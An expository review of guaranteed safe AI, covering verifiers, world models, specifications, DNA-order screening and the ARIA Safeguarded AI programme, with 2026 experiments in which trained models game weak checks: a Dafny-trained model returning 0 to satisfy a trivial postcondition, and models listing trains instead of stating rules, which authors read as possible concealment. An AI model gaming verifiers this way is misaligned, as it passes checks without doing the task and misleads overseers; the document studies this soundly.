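Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can be an uninterpretable neural network, because only outputs that pass the verifier take effect, so no one has to prove anything about the network's weights.

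The guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible, an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification or, more weakly, an estimate that converges on a valid bound as the verifier uses more computing power. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, where feasible by allowing for more possibilities than can really occur.

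It helps to separate the guarantee from the thing people want to know, which is how likely the system is to do harm. Harm can occur because the system breaks its specification or because it does harm while meeting it. The system can break a specification it has passed if the verifier's bound allows for that or if the world model is wrong. So

P(harm) ≤ δ + η + h,

where δ is the verifier's bound on the probability of breaking the specification in the model, η is the probability that the world departs from the model during the period in question, and h is the probability that the system meets the specification and does harm anyway. The verifier calculates δ. For η, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system with a proof then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million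 and the system takes 10,000 steps, η is about 1%.

The remaining term, h, measures the specification error. If h is 5%, the total is about 6% with a perfect proof, and 5% if the model is also perfect. The engineering record supports this division, since errors in the connecting code count towards η and omissions from the specifications towards h.

### Where the specification comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are hard to write. They conclude that, because of Goodhart's law, a system that is good at planning may need a highly accurate specification. They rank ways of obtaining one from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context). Most of their practical suggestions fall in the middle of this range.

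The most modest approach is to write narrow properties by hand, such as that a robot will not collide with anything or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Engineers who design automatic controllers do this routinely. It can be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For instance, engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means for the car's camera software to recognise one correctly.

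A conservative specification is sufficient for safety but not necessary. In the notation of the sorting example, designers shrink S, the set of outputs that pass, until it lies entirely inside A, the set they would accept on reflection. This reduces false positives but also rejects some good outputs. One proposal of this kind requires that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world, which would exclude much useful work.

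Designers who cannot settle on one definition of harm can assign probabilities to several. Suppose three definitions have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a plan violates only the third. The plan then has a 10% probability of violating the specification, so a verifier with a 1% limit on that probability rejects it, even though the two more likely definitions permit it. This protects against choosing the wrong definition from the list, but it does not help if all the definitions omit the same harm.

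People can also try to learn a specification from data about human choices. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited data usually fit many different reward functions, that the results depend heavily on assumptions about how people choose, and that the learned function is hard to interpret. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree, but someone still has to decide which candidate is right in those cases.

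They also require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, which rules out an unlimited score such as total revenue. Once the system has met the specification, it gains nothing by optimising for it further, which relieves the pressure that leads to Goodhart's law. But the AI may still be optimising something else, such as profit, and choosing among all the outputs that pass. If the most profitable of those outputs exploits an omission in the specification, the AI will tend to find it.

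Ammann describes a way to limit that choice in the earlier article *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI could be required to prove that its solution is the only one that meets the specification. It could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. With 1,024 acceptable solutions, it would have ten bits with which to steer the outcome. The sorting requirements on order and counts allow only one solution, but few practical tasks do, and the only solution to a faulty specification can still be a bad one.

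### Treating the written objective as evidence

Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI has to learn what the person wants from their behaviour, so it has a reason to accept correction.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to a written objective. It assumes that the designer chose the proxy because it produced good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. The agent therefore treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward function. A candidate reward function is more probable the higher it scores the behaviour that the proxy produces in those environments. The probability that a designer with a given true reward would write this proxy is proportional to exp(β × R), where R is the true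 return of that behaviour and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a distribution over true rewards.

Their main example is a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt but not lava. The designer's environments contained no lava, so its omission from the proxy reward is not evidence that it is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that a shortcut across it adds 2 by being shorter. The shortcut is then worth −8, 2 or 12 relative to the ordinary route. The average is 2, so an agent that maximises expected reward still takes the shortcut despite its uncertainty. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the ordinary route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a cautious planner of this kind, and in their grid worlds it entered lava less often than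 an agent that took the proxy literally.

This caution also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things that would have been good. The method can also fail if the proxy was already wrong in the situations the designer considered. Amazon's recruiting tool learned from past hires in the setting the company cared about, so an agent that trusted the proxy there would have reproduced the bias. Inverse reward design is therefore most useful against extremal failures, where a proxy is applied outside its familiar range. As with a distribution over specifications, the true reward must be among the possibilities the agent considers.

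### Proofs about symbols and harm in the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that strong guarantees about AI's effects on the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Dickson's main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that flaws in the software's own design would not make it fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of that risk.

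Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model does not have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without giving the temperature. Such a model also does not need complete data about starting conditions, another requirement that Dickson thinks nobody can meet. It must, however, allow for everything that might really happen. Engineers can add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge.

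Dickson is right about what a proof establishes, and Ammann is right that useful guarantees don't require an exact model. It is unclear whether anyone can build a model of a complicated situation that is loose enough to be true but still precise enough to be useful. For example, a prediction that the temperature will stay below 5,000 degrees is true but has no practical use. One critic, in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that such useful approximations are feasible. The sceptics get some support from the three distributed systems, whose assumptions failed even in the comparatively tidy setting of operating systems and networks.

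Dickson's claim that supporters expect failure rates of 0% is less fair. Martinez Suñe points out that the original proposal allows specifications that include probabilities of harm. The proposal also accepts bounds and estimates as guarantees, though a bound is only as reliable as the model behind it.

The strongest objections concern harm. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model does not solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". People then have to be convinced that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains why harmlessness is harder to prove than security. Programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in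 opposite directions, because both motors are in the model. To prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, they would have to describe every way the program could affect every other system.

Supporters reply that they mostly propose verifying narrower properties. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is good, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Some designs narrow the property further. In one, a capable controller runs a system while a simpler backup stands by, and the verifier checks only that the backup could still return the system to safety if it took over within the next few steps. The designers don't have to prove that the capable controller is safe in general, but they still have to specify which states count as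 safe.

This reply works for narrow properties, but for broad ones it amounts to accepting the objection. Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues also observe that other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between intention and specification, and that theirs at least lets outsiders inspect the specification. Both observations are fair, but inspection reduces h only if somebody notices what is missing.

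### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis machines make genetic sequences to order, and people worry that someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Proponents and critics of guaranteed safe AI both use this example. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which is a narrow property. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe a system that would reject any sequence usable for making pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that benefit human health. The reply that critics have attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal is only partly right, because the paper contains both the narrow version and the broad one.

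| Condition on the machine | What a proof could establish | Harm that would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse sequences on a list | No order that matches the list gets made | Dangerous sequences missing from the list, or altered beyond the matching rule |
| Make only sequences on an approved list | Nothing else gets made | Mistakes by the people who approve sequences, and harmful uses of approved ones |
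| Refuse anything that could let a virus enter human cells | The model predicts no entry | Toxins, diseases of crops and animals, and routes of entry that the model omits |
| Refuse anything harmful | Nothing yet, because nobody can write the condition | Unknown |

The condition in the first row is simple to write. If D is the list and m(x, d) is true when the order x resembles the listed sequence d closely enough, the machine may make x only if m(x, d) is false for every d in D. Programmers could prove that the machine's software follows this rule. However, a strict definition of resemblance lets through altered versions of listed sequences, and a loose one blocks harmless orders. Under either definition, the proof does not cover a pathogen that biologists have not yet described.

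An approved list deals with unknown pathogens by refusing every unfamiliar sequence. It would also refuse most new research until a committee had examined it, so the committee would decide what is harmful instead of the machine. This division of labour is sensible because people can use evidence that nobody could formalise, but the proof then contributes nothing to the biological judgement.

Ammann proposes a condition that does involve biology, which is that a new virus must be unable to infect people. Dickson had argued that predicting a new virus's effects would take a simulation of a whole human body, and noted that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that there is no need to know how ill a virus would make someone, because it is enough to model how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface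 of human cells, in a tiny patch of membrane, and check whether the virus could get in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. Ammann acknowledges that the test would block some useful gene therapies and that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

The proposal shows how easily a conservative condition can leave something out. HIV normally needs two different proteins on the cell surface, CD4 and a co-receptor, to enter a cell. A check that modelled the virus with one protein at a time could find no entry in either case and pass it. Ammann also suggests flagging any fragment that binds strongly to human membrane proteins, which would catch HIV because its outer protein binds to CD4. But Ammann notes that binding alone is too broad a test, because many useful drugs also bind to such proteins. Biologists know to check for the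 combined effect of both proteins because they have studied HIV for decades, but they would have no such knowledge of a virus that used a mechanism unknown to them.

The critics clearly have the stronger case on the broadest condition. Discussing an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The figure is rhetorical, but nobody in the exchange has offered a specification that would make such a proof possible.

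Even with the list-based conditions, someone must still show that the proof applies to the physical machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This problem looks tractable for a machine with a narrow job, but the safeguards add more assumptions that attackers can test.

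### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying gatekeeper.

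The programme has since changed direction. According to Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, it moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools for modelling and proof, because general models had improved faster than expected. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the agency dropped a planned call for projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, such as power grids, and made cybersecurity the main focus. Existing projects of that kind will run until their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the latest funding round as open from 4 September to 31 October 2026. The round will support a small number of projects.

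ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. But it does mean the programme will produce less evidence on the point in dispute. Verification already had its best record in cybersecurity, where a specification can often describe what the software should do without defining harm to people.

Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and says that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that help people express what they want and tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. A call that closed in July 2026 invited teams to build verified components and to attack them. Attackers are well placed to find false assumptions, which made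 up most of the errors in the distributed systems. They are less likely to notice that a specification omits something its users wanted, unless they can exploit the omission.

### Looking for specification errors by coverage

Chip designers and makers of self-driving vehicles have long had to search for such omissions without a complete specification. Many use coverage-driven verification. Engineers list the dimensions along which situations can vary, generate many combinations automatically, check the system's behaviour in each, and record which they have tried. Five dimensions with four values each give 1,024 combinations but only 160 pairs of values from different dimensions, so a team can cover every pair with far fewer tests than it would need to cover every combination.

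One of the method's originators argues that many alignment failures resemble ordinary bugs and that engineers could find them the same way. In an invented example, a medical AI learns to be careful when a doctor is present instead of when a case is severe, because a doctor was usually present for the severe cases in its training data. Testers who vary severity and supervision separately will try severe cases without a doctor and find the fault. This is goal misgeneralisation, since the reward was correct. In another example, the system marks borderline symptoms as resolved because that raises its reward and nobody had ruled it out. This is a specification error, which the designers can correct once they see it.

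The originator claims, from professional experience rather than a published count, that specification errors do far more damage than ordinary implementation errors. This seems to conflict with the 3 in 16 among the distributed systems, but the two kinds of system differ greatly. A self-driving car meets situations that its designers never discussed, while a protocol for keeping computers in agreement has a short and well-studied purpose.

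The originator also says the proposal does not extend to systems that strategically deceive their testers. When testers stop finding new faults, the remaining risk may be acceptable, the tests may have become stuck, or the system may be adapting to them. The results alone may not show which explanation is correct. A faithful agent has no hidden aim, so only the first two explanations can apply to it.

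The other limit applies to faithful agents too. Engineers can cover only the dimensions they have listed, and many specification errors are impossible to list in advance, even though they are obvious once found. In one case, a delivery robot stood still at the end of a crossing and prevented a wheelchair user from getting off the road. Nobody had thought to write that a robot doing nothing could be dangerous. A team that had varied only how robots move could have reached full coverage without testing what happens when a robot blocks someone's way by standing still.

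## Experiments with an exact checker and a weak specification

A gap in a specification may do no harm for years if nobody writes a program that exploits it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes such programs more likely, because they earn the same reward as correct ones. Some checkers also misapply their own rules, which makes it harder to tell why a bad output passed. If the checker applies its rule correctly, the rule must be at fault. Two experiments from 2026 study this case. One trained a model to write programs for a verifier that requires a proof. The other tested whether models asked for a logical rule would give a list of answers instead.

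### Training a model against Dafny

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program comes with preconditions, which limit the inputs it has to handle, and postconditions, which its output must meet. The verifier accepts the program only if it can prove that the postconditions hold for every input the preconditions allow.

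The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each task, it received an English description, the formal conditions and an empty program body to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and kept 265 for validation. The model wrote eight programs for each training task. A program scored 1 if it compiled and Dafny proved that it met the formal conditions, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Training then raised the probability of programs that scored above the average of the eight.

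Tan blocked the easiest way to pass a verifier, which is to change what it has to prove. The reward function gave 0 if the conditions in a finished program differed from the originals, or if the program contained certain commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof. The model could still exploit the original conditions without changing them.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, although the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752. Tan's abstract gives the validation rewards as 2.2% and 58.1%, but these are not quite pass rates, because programs that only compiled earned 0.1. At the best checkpoint, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified. Part of the improvement was in basic competence, since an average of 0.022 means that at most 22% of the untrained model's programs both compiled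 and passed the tampering check.

### Two programs that verified

Tan then read the model's outputs on five validation tasks. In one, called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model's program only set the result to 0. Dafny proved that 0 is not negative, so the program earned the full reward. As with the sorting program that returned an empty list, Dafny had correctly verified a useless program. The prompt included an English description of the task, but only the formal conditions affected the reward.

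Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm with dimensions a and b. The task file already contained a helper function that calculated ab − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program called the helper and returned its value, which is 6 for a 3 by 4 farm.

Tan classes both programs as specification hacking, but they fail in different ways. The packing program gives a wrong answer whenever the right one is not 0. The farm program gives the right area, provided the helper's formula is right, and its user would gain nothing from having the formula written out a second time. It is a failure only if the goal is to train a model that can work out algorithms for itself, which was Tan's goal. A count of "hacks" would therefore overstate the number of faulty programs.

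The thesis also defines a stricter measure of success, which requires a program to verify, leave the specification intact and avoid the forbidden commands. A program that returns 0 meets all three requirements, so it still counts as a success. The measure is designed to catch tampering, but a program can exploit a weak postcondition without tampering.

These outputs show that a model trained against a sound verifier exploited weak specifications, but not how often. The five tasks are less than 2% of the validation set, and Tan describes the reading as diagnostic, not exhaustive, so nobody can calculate from it how much of the 0.581 came from programs like these. Over training, the code that the model added became shorter, and its answers to the five tasks settled into fixed forms. Both exploitation and learning short, correct solutions would produce this pattern.

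### What filtering the tasks changed

To remove weak specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score each task from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, on how faithfully its specification matched the English description, and on how much the specification gave away. This time Tan started from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark that had supplied the first set. The filter kept 1,149 of them, including 196 of the 677 from the same source as the first experiment.

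A new training run on the filtered tasks produced much lower rewards. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model was not simply memorising its training tasks. Tan interprets this to mean that the reward had become harder to obtain and more closely tied to real skill.

That is plausible, but the filter also removed easy tasks, the new set drew on seven more sources, and the model had to return its code in a more structured format. Any of these changes could have lowered the reward, so the drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how much the model had gained from weak specifications. A cleaner experiment would keep the same tasks and repair only their postconditions.

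Tan next trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, allowing it up to four attempts at each task and showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% before training to a peak of 32.5%, and was 31.1% at the end. The abstract instead reports an improvement "from 9.7% to 31.1%". The 9.7% figure matches the smaller model's final reward with one attempt, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effects of a different model and extra attempts.

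### A frozen specification and a separate patch

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a training setup with stronger protection against tampering. The reward gives the model partial credit for each part of a proof it completes. An audit compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, and a program with an altered specification scores lower than an honest but incomplete attempt. After training, a 35-billion-parameter model wrote verified programs for 93.5% of held-out tasks on one benchmark and 100% on another, SWE-Proof.

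SWE-Proof takes reported problems in real Python projects and pairs each with a formal specification of the behaviour that a repair should produce. The model writes a separate program and proves that it meets the specification. In a further experiment, the model also had to repair the project itself. After training, 88.1% of attempts produced a fully verified program, but only 72.5% produced a repair that passed the project's own tests, which the model never saw. At least 15.6% of attempts therefore produced a valid proof but a failed repair.

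The figure may include implementation errors as well as specification errors, because the verifier checked only the separate program. A model could prove the right behaviour there and then implement it badly in the project. Training did not widen the gap between the two rates, which were 76.1% and 59.6% beforehand, a difference of 16.5 points. However, the reward in this experiment included the results of the project's tests, so we don't know what would have happened if the model had trained on the proofs alone.

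### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a weak specification whose exploits they could count. Each task describes a set of trains, the cars in each train, and whether it goes east or west. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the directions. In the smallest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

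The usual verifier checks that the proposed rule gives the correct direction for every train in the task. The statement "train 0 goes east" passes this check, although it explains nothing and does not predict the direction of a new train. The prompt asks for the pattern in the trains' attributes, but the verifier does not check for one.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists with isomorphic perturbation testing. They give every train and car a new name, leave colours and other attributes unchanged, and run the same answer through the verifier again. The rule about red cars still passes, but the statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. Researchers need only the model's answer to run the test, so they can apply it to commercial models whose internal workings they cannot inspect.

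The renaming test detects rules that list trains by name, but it can miss rules that list them by their features. If each eastbound train has its own combination of features, a model could write one clause for each train, such as "a train goes east if it has a short red car and three wheels, or a long blue car and no roof". This answer would pass the test even though it is still a list. Testing rules on trains that were not in the prompt would usually expose both kinds of list.

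Each model gave one answer to each of 1,000 tasks, divided equally into four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Passed both checks, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
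| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest tasks, an evaluator who relied on the usual verifier would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, above GPT-5. The verifier accepted about 77% of nano's answers and about 50% of GPT-5's, but nearly all of nano's accepted answers were shortcuts.

For GPT-5 mini, Helff and colleagues report 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, though their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 at high effort. They suggest that models may use extra computation to find ways round the verifier. The extra computation also helped GPT-5 mini solve more tasks properly. On the hardest tasks, the share of its answers that passed both checks rose from 8% to 44% as effort increased. Among the answers that the usual verifier accepted, none were shortcuts at low effort,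 about a quarter were at medium and about a third were at high.

Shortcuts were much more common on difficult tasks, with about 40 in the easier half and 460 in the harder half across all models. GPT-5 nano produced almost three-quarters of the total, so the combined figures mostly reflect one model. GPT-5, which solved the most tasks properly, took only 4 shortcuts, far fewer than GPT-5 nano or GPT-5 mini at high effort. This goes against the simple expectation that a stronger optimiser will exploit a faulty specification more. Helff and colleagues think that models fall back on listing when they cannot find the rule, which would explain why GPT-5 took fewer shortcuts than those two. It would not explain why GPT-5 mini at low effort took none, even though it solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.

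Some answers gave the list in the form of a rule, such as "a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or car 10_1". Helff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. The form is weak evidence for that, because the prompt asked for a rule and a model could write its list as one simply to follow the instruction.

### Two training runs with different verifiers

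Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to RLVR because no model without such training took any. But OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the commercial models, so which of them had RLVR is a presumption. Among the open models, two sizes of OLMo-3 had RLVR and took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR, took 13. On this evidence, RLVR is not sufficient to produce shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. The copies differed only in their reward, which came from the usual verifier for one and from the verifier with renamed trains for the other. Throughout training, they scored both copies out of 10 under each verifier.

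In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score under the usual verifier kept rising while the score under the renamed one levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. The model was getting better at passing the weak check without producing better rules, although the rules did not get worse. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero. The runs differed only in their specification, so the weaker one must have caused the shortcuts, unless the difference between two single runs arose by chance.

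The second run is weaker evidence that the renamed verifier fixes the problem. A gap near zero means the model did not rely on lists of names, but it does not rule out lists of features, which would pass both verifiers and leave no gap.

The study also uses only one kind of task. Listing the answers works here because the verifier tests a rule on the same trains that the model was given. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far the results extend to other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics.

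### How often specifications are too weak

Tan's tasks came from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Vericoding is their word for having a model write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and Lean (a proof assistant used mainly in mathematics). At least one of the models they tested solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the main set of Lean tasks.

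Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another, and a language model also judged the translations. To look for flaws that the judging had missed, Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, at most about 125 programs in total. In this small sample, about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

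It also included only successes, which makes weak specifications look more common than they are in the benchmark. Suppose 50 of 1,000 specifications are weak, and a model satisfies all of the weak ones but only half of the others. It succeeds 525 times, and 9.5% of its successes have weak specifications, although only 5% of the tasks do. Bursuc and colleagues reported one group of 4,006 Lean tasks separately because its specifications were weaker, and models solved 42% of those tasks. The higher share is the relevant one for anyone who trains on a model's successes, because training reinforces those programs.

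Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found a more extreme case when they reproduced an earlier method. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs in Dafny, which the Dafny tools then translated into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little beyond basic properties, such as that the program would finish. The example in the method's prompt also had no postcondition, and the model probably copied its form.

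Even so, about 93% of all the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, so the model had mostly written correct code. A program's verified status gave almost no information about whether it was correct.

In their own system, Vempaty and colleagues require every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. They tested it on two sets of Rust problems, and 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified programs in one set and 14.8% of 1,545 in the other still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests, rather than in the specification.

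They then examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed the hidden tests. They compared the preconditions with a reference and turned the postconditions into a small program that had to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Only 535 of the 1,316 specifications, or 41%, passed. By this standard, faulty specifications were much more common than faulty programs.

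A weak postcondition lets a bad program pass verification, but it does not cause a model to write one. The model in this system earned no reward for exploiting gaps in the specification, and its programs also had to pass the examples in the problem description. Tan's model, by contrast, had been trained on the verifier's verdicts. The results are consistent with the view that weak specifications do most of their harm when a model is optimised against them, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

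### Models as authors of specifications

Writing specifications by hand is slow, so researchers have also tested how well models can do it. CLEVER, one of two 2025 benchmarks that set this task in Lean, has 161 problems. For each one, the model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, then write a program and prove it correct. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 0.621%, or one problem in 161, and notes that a failure could come from a bad specification, a bad program or an inability to find the proof.

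VERINA has 189 problems and tests the writing of code, specifications and proofs separately, but it judges a specification mainly by comparing it with a reference. On a benchmark of this kind, a model that repeats an omission in the reference gets full marks.

Clover, a 2023 proposal, instead checks whether different accounts of the same task, including the code and the formal specification, are consistent. For Cowbell Packing, the code and the postcondition would be consistent, since 0 is not negative, but a third account that gave the right answer for some input would contradict the program. The method cannot detect a misunderstanding repeated in every account, which is a serious risk if one model writes them all.

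Yang and colleagues test specifications on individual cases. Experts wrote specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, another proof assistant, and six models wrote their own after seeing the English description and a correct program. For each problem, a model then tried to prove that the specification allowed known correct outputs, 756 on average. It also tried to prove that the specification allowed any of ten wrong outputs, which the researchers had produced by putting small errors into the correct program.

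The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 46 of the 164 problems (28%), and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, for two. A good specification could also fail, because the model that searched for proofs could not always find one. Only 50 of the 164 expert specifications passed even the first half of the test, so by this measure the best model did almost as well as the experts.

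The most common fault was code that Rocq could not read, which affected 22% of even the best model's specifications. Among the specifications that allowed all the correct outputs, the test found none that allowed a wrong one. The test would probably have caught a condition as loose as "the result is not negative", but it used only ten wrong outputs per problem and may have missed subtler omissions. The problems were also simple, and the models could consult a program known to be correct.

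People usually want to verify a program because they do not know whether it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 C programs from programming contests, of which 903 gave wrong answers. Each model received the English requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. If the program is wrong, verification against a faithful specification should fail.

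Faulty programs sometimes passed verification, either because the specification was too weak or because it described the program instead of the requirement. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the first. It would satisfy a weak specification that requires only that the result occur in the list. It would also satisfy a specification, based on the program itself, that requires the result to be the first number.

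Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model work out the conditions from the requirement before it used the program, then having a second model judge whether to revise them. Neither this nor other prompting methods fully solved the problem. The formal specifications were also worse than ordinary-language reasoning about the program at predicting whether it met its requirement. The models included GPT-5.5, so the problem is not confined to older systems.

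Models can write conditions that are too weak even when they are given a correct program. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that the length of a list is at least 0, which no program could violate. The study tested assertions by making small changes to a correct program, and many assertions failed to reject the altered versions. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) lets a model test its specification on sample cases and revise it after seeing the errors. This can remove contradictions with the samples, but it can reveal a missing condition only if the samples include a case that exposes it.

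### Theorems that state the wrong thing

Proof assistants have the same limitation in mathematics. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches the original theorem. Seemingly harmless choices in formalising it can change its meaning. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. No natural number x satisfies x + 5 = 3, but someone who first rearranged the equation to x = 3 − 5 could prove in Lean that x = 0 is a solution.

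Bursuc and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in theorems that Lean had accepted. In their benchmark, a Lean specification is a theorem about a program, and the model has to write the program and prove the theorem. They read a sample of the successes and found that some of the theorems were too weak to capture what the program was for, although Lean had checked the proofs correctly. These weaknesses came from the original sources, whereas many of the weak Verus specifications had become weaker when they were translated.

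Experts can avoid such errors, but it takes time. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians used Lean to check a difficult modern result by Peter Scholze. A team of experts needed a month to state its key intermediate theorem in Lean before anyone could begin to prove it.

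## Experiments with a checker that makes mistakes

Most checkers that developers train models on are less reliable than Dafny. A reward model, a short test suite or a language model acting as judge can accept bad answers and reject good ones. To measure the effect of these errors, researchers train a model on the flawed score and track a more accurate score that they don't use in training. The flawed score is still a useful proxy while both scores rise. If it keeps rising while the more accurate score falls, training is making the model worse at the intended task.

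### A reward model graded by a larger one

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the best-known early experiment of this kind. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far developers can optimise against a reward model trained on human preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the gold model to score the language model's answers.

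They tried two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score starts at zero. The a term produces the early gains, and the b term eventually reverses them.

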